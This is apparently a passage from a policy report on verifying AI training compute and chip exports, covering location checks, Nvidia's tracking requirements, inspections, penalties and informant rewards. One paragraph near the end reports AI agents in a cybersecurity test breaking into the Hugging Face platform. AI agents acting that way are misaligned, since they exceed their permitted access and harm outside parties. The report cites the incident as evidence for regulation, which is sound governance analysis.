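Lowering a threshold as training becomes more efficient covers more of the capable models, but it also covers smaller sites, which are harder to find. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models might still have taken more, which is consistent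 with the disclosure.

### Location verification step by step

A location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in each chip and keeps a record that lets others recognise the chip's signature.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
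4. The server checks the signature and stops the clock.
5. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server.

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which would reduce the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. A regulator should normally use the larger figure, because the operator might have a link faster than fibre.

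Suppose an exporter sold the chip to a data centre in southern Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. The Chinese mainland and the island of Hainan are both more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply would rule them out. If heavy traffic slowed the reply to 30 milliseconds, it would show only that the chip was within 4,500 kilometres of Singapore, a range that includes much of China. That result would be inconclusive, because a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip.

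The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is so close to China that a server there would have to receive the chip's reply within about a millisecond to rule out a Chinese location, and the chip may take much of that time to produce its signature. Using several servers in different places can narrow the chip's possible location further.

The check also does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent it over the internet without affecting the result. A chip that never replies may be broken, in storage or smuggled, so the law needs a rule for chips that don't reply. It could, for instance, give the owner 14 days to produce the chip or explain what happened to it.

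### Demonstrations and the industry's doubts

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a government might not have to build its own network. A dedicated network would cost little compared with the value of the chips. The policy institute IAPS estimated that it would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An earlier estimate cited by Ansari was below $1 million over several years, with only a few dozen servers.

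Chipmakers call the technology untested and worry that foreign customers will not trust it. Chinese officials have questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure, and buyers elsewhere might choose Huawei if they thought American chips were being used to spy on them. Nvidia responded to one tracking proposal by saying that it does not install "secret tracking devices", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

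A timed reply reveals only a maximum distance and nothing about the data on the chip, so the privacy objection is weaker than it sounds. The security objection is stronger. CNAS favours such checks but accepts that commercial security features usually don't protect against a skilled attacker who has the hardware. If someone extracted a chip's key, another machine could reply in its place. The demonstrations show that honest owners can prove where their chips are, but not yet how well the method works against a determined smuggler.

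### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

Nvidia itself has since begun to require tracking. In November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol in its Fleet Intelligence software to become official partners, which get preferred access to chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg). A wider requirement of 30 November covers all specialist AI cloud companies, or "neoclouds", outside the United States, and Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

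The customer installs a small program on its servers that reports on the chips' health, use and configuration. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia can also check signed evidence, daily or on request, that each chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. This check does not support the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200. The H100 demonstration suggests that this is a limit of the software, since the chip itself can prove its identity.

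The software covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. A smuggler could leave it off the smuggled chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The software is therefore most useful alongside sales records. If Nvidia sold a company 1,000 chips and only 930 report, an auditor can ask about the other 70.

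TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to customers who ignore it. Nvidia could refuse to supply them, but it would lose the sale. A statute could remove that conflict of interest by requiring every manufacturer to report missing chips to Commerce.

### What inspectors can see

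Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers, copy logs and interview staff. Ansari rates on-site inspection as ready to use, because it needs no new technology. Its main weakness is that it only shows where chips are at the time of the visit. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors before sending them to China. Weekly location checks would have made this much harder, so inspections and location checks work better together.

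Inspectors need good records to establish what the chips computed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, purpose and model. They designed the log to verify an agreed slowdown, but it would also help a regulator check a compute estimate. They accept that a basic version would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, and argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If auditors could measure training compute that accurately, the range in which it was unclear whether a model exceeded the 10^25 threshold would shrink to between 9.4 × 10^24 and 1.06 × 10^25.

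The number of data centres limits how often inspectors can visit each one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A team that made 400 visits a year could visit every site above 10 megawatts about once every one to three years, but would need 25 to 75 years to visit every site above 0.1 megawatts.

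### Which hardware checks are ready

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 hardware-based ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI computing, some of which fall into more than one group:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, on-site inspection, suspending cloud accounts |
| Needs engineering | Customer identity checks across providers, software location checks, chip registries |
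| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of training, secure off-switches |
| Only a concept | Training runs that start only when several governments approve |

A regulator mainly needs to know how much compute a developer really used, but the mechanisms that would show this are among the least mature. The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and the firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in December 2026, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

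Attestation, a chip's signed report on itself, could also help, but the versions Ansari reviewed did not work across several chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest verifying which chips are connected, for example by encrypting the links between them. This would help to confirm the number of chips, N in the Commission's formula. Their workshop report leaves open how to protect the mechanism from attackers with a state's resources.

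Ansari argues that tamper-proof chips are the wrong goal. A government laboratory can probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be slow and expensive. It may be enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can find later, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. That standard seems sensible for domestic law too, as long as inspectors do examine the chips in person.

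Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the threshold falls, officials will still be able to track new chips, because so few companies make them, and to monitor sites they already know about. They expect efforts to find hidden sites to fail. A government that wants good records in 2030 should therefore start registering chips now, while the manufacturers can still say where most of them went.

### Penalties under each legal vehicle

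| Legal vehicle | Main penalties | Where they are weakest |
|---|---|---|
| US government contract | Loss of the contract; up to three times the government's losses for false claims | Developers with little government business |
| US export controls | Refused licences; fines of up to twice the value of the deal; prison | Foreign shell companies that have disappeared |
| EU AI Act | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall of the model | Developers with no business in the EU |
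| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Very large developers; smaller ones face no civil penalty |

An agency can usually stop buying for ordinary commercial reasons, so it needs little proof of a breach to end a contract. The False Claims Act is harsher but more difficult to use. Suppose a developer falsely certified that an outsider had tested its model, and an agency paid $10 million for the service. If a court decided that the agency had lost the whole sum, the developer would owe three times that, $30 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. The developer would argue that the service had worked and the agency had lost very little. The Act covers only false statements made knowingly or recklessly, so an honest compute estimate with documented assumptions should be safe.

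Export officials can refuse a licence before any harm occurs, which may hurt a company that depends on foreign sales more than a fine would. An exporter that illegally sold chips worth $50 million could also face a civil penalty of $100 million, and individuals who deliberately break the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. These powers weaken once the chips have left the country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the conditions on H200 licences are hard to audit or enforce when the chips are already in China, and asks whether intelligence agencies are now better placed to check compliance.

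The EU's maximum fine is €15 million for a developer with worldwide turnover below €500 million. Above that, the maximum rises with turnover, so a developer with turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The European Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk.

Developers that sign an approved code of practice can expect the Commission to focus its checks on whether they follow the code, and it may reduce a fine because of their commitments. Developers that do not sign may receive more requests for information and access. This approach saves staff time, but signing does not show how much compute a developer used for training, so the Commission should still check some signatories' figures.

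The penalty for reporting a wrong compute figure should depend on why it was wrong. A developer that kept its logs but misjudged its utilisation might only have to correct the figure and take on the duties it had missed. One that destroyed its logs or left out a training run should face a much larger penalty. Otherwise, a developer close to the threshold would be better off keeping poor records.

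### Too few officials, and rewards for informants

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, is small for the amount of work it has. In September 2025, Transformer described its resources as "extremely constrained" and said that stopping smuggling had proved almost impossible. The bureau has since also taken on the remote-access rule, which involves data-centre licences and monthly reports. New sources of evidence will only add to its workload unless staff have time to read them.

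Informants can save some of that time by telling officials where to look. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected when their original information leads to a successful export case. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bureau would have 120 days to open a secure website for reports and would have to start a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who reported violations lawfully.

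The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Like any bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it by then.

The rewards could work well against an established supplier, because its employees know which customers look suspicious and the government can collect fines from it. They offer less to someone who exposes a shell company that can't pay a fine, because the reward is a share of the money collected. The bill could fix this by paying a modest fixed reward from its compliance fund when a tip leads officials to smuggled chips. The 60-day deadline could also become a burden if the rewards attract thousands of reports and Congress provides no extra investigators.

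The Act covers only export violations. Someone who knows that a developer lied to win a federal contract can already sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep part of any money recovered. California law protects employees who report certain dangers at a frontier developer but pays them nothing.

### Signs that a trigger is failing

Companies may cluster just below a threshold. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted more than a million legally shipped AI chips that manufacturers had designed for China to stay within American limits. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has advised neoclouds to keep Chinese clients to 49 per cent of their customers, just under an existing test based on more than half of a site's computing power. Clustering doesn't always mean the limit has failed, since a limit is supposed to make some companies do less. It becomes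 a problem when products just below the threshold are almost as dangerous as those above it, or when independent records contradict the declared figures.

Missing chips are harder to dismiss. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributed about 1.1 million of them to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them, leaving perhaps a million untraced. A million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about three days at 40 per cent utilisation, although nobody suggests that the missing chips are all in one place. A regulator should worry most if the number of untraced chips keeps growing after manufacturers start reporting their sales.

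A serious incident involving a model below the threshold is more direct evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that relying on a 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. McCandlish was arguing for a lower threshold, which would probably cover more of Anthropic's own models.

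The regulator can also find signs of non-compliance or weak checking in its own files. If developers near the threshold keep assuming 30 per cent utilisation while those well above it report 50 per cent, officials should ask for the logs. If no developer has ever corrected a figure or notified late, it is more likely that nobody is checking than that every developer is complying perfectly.
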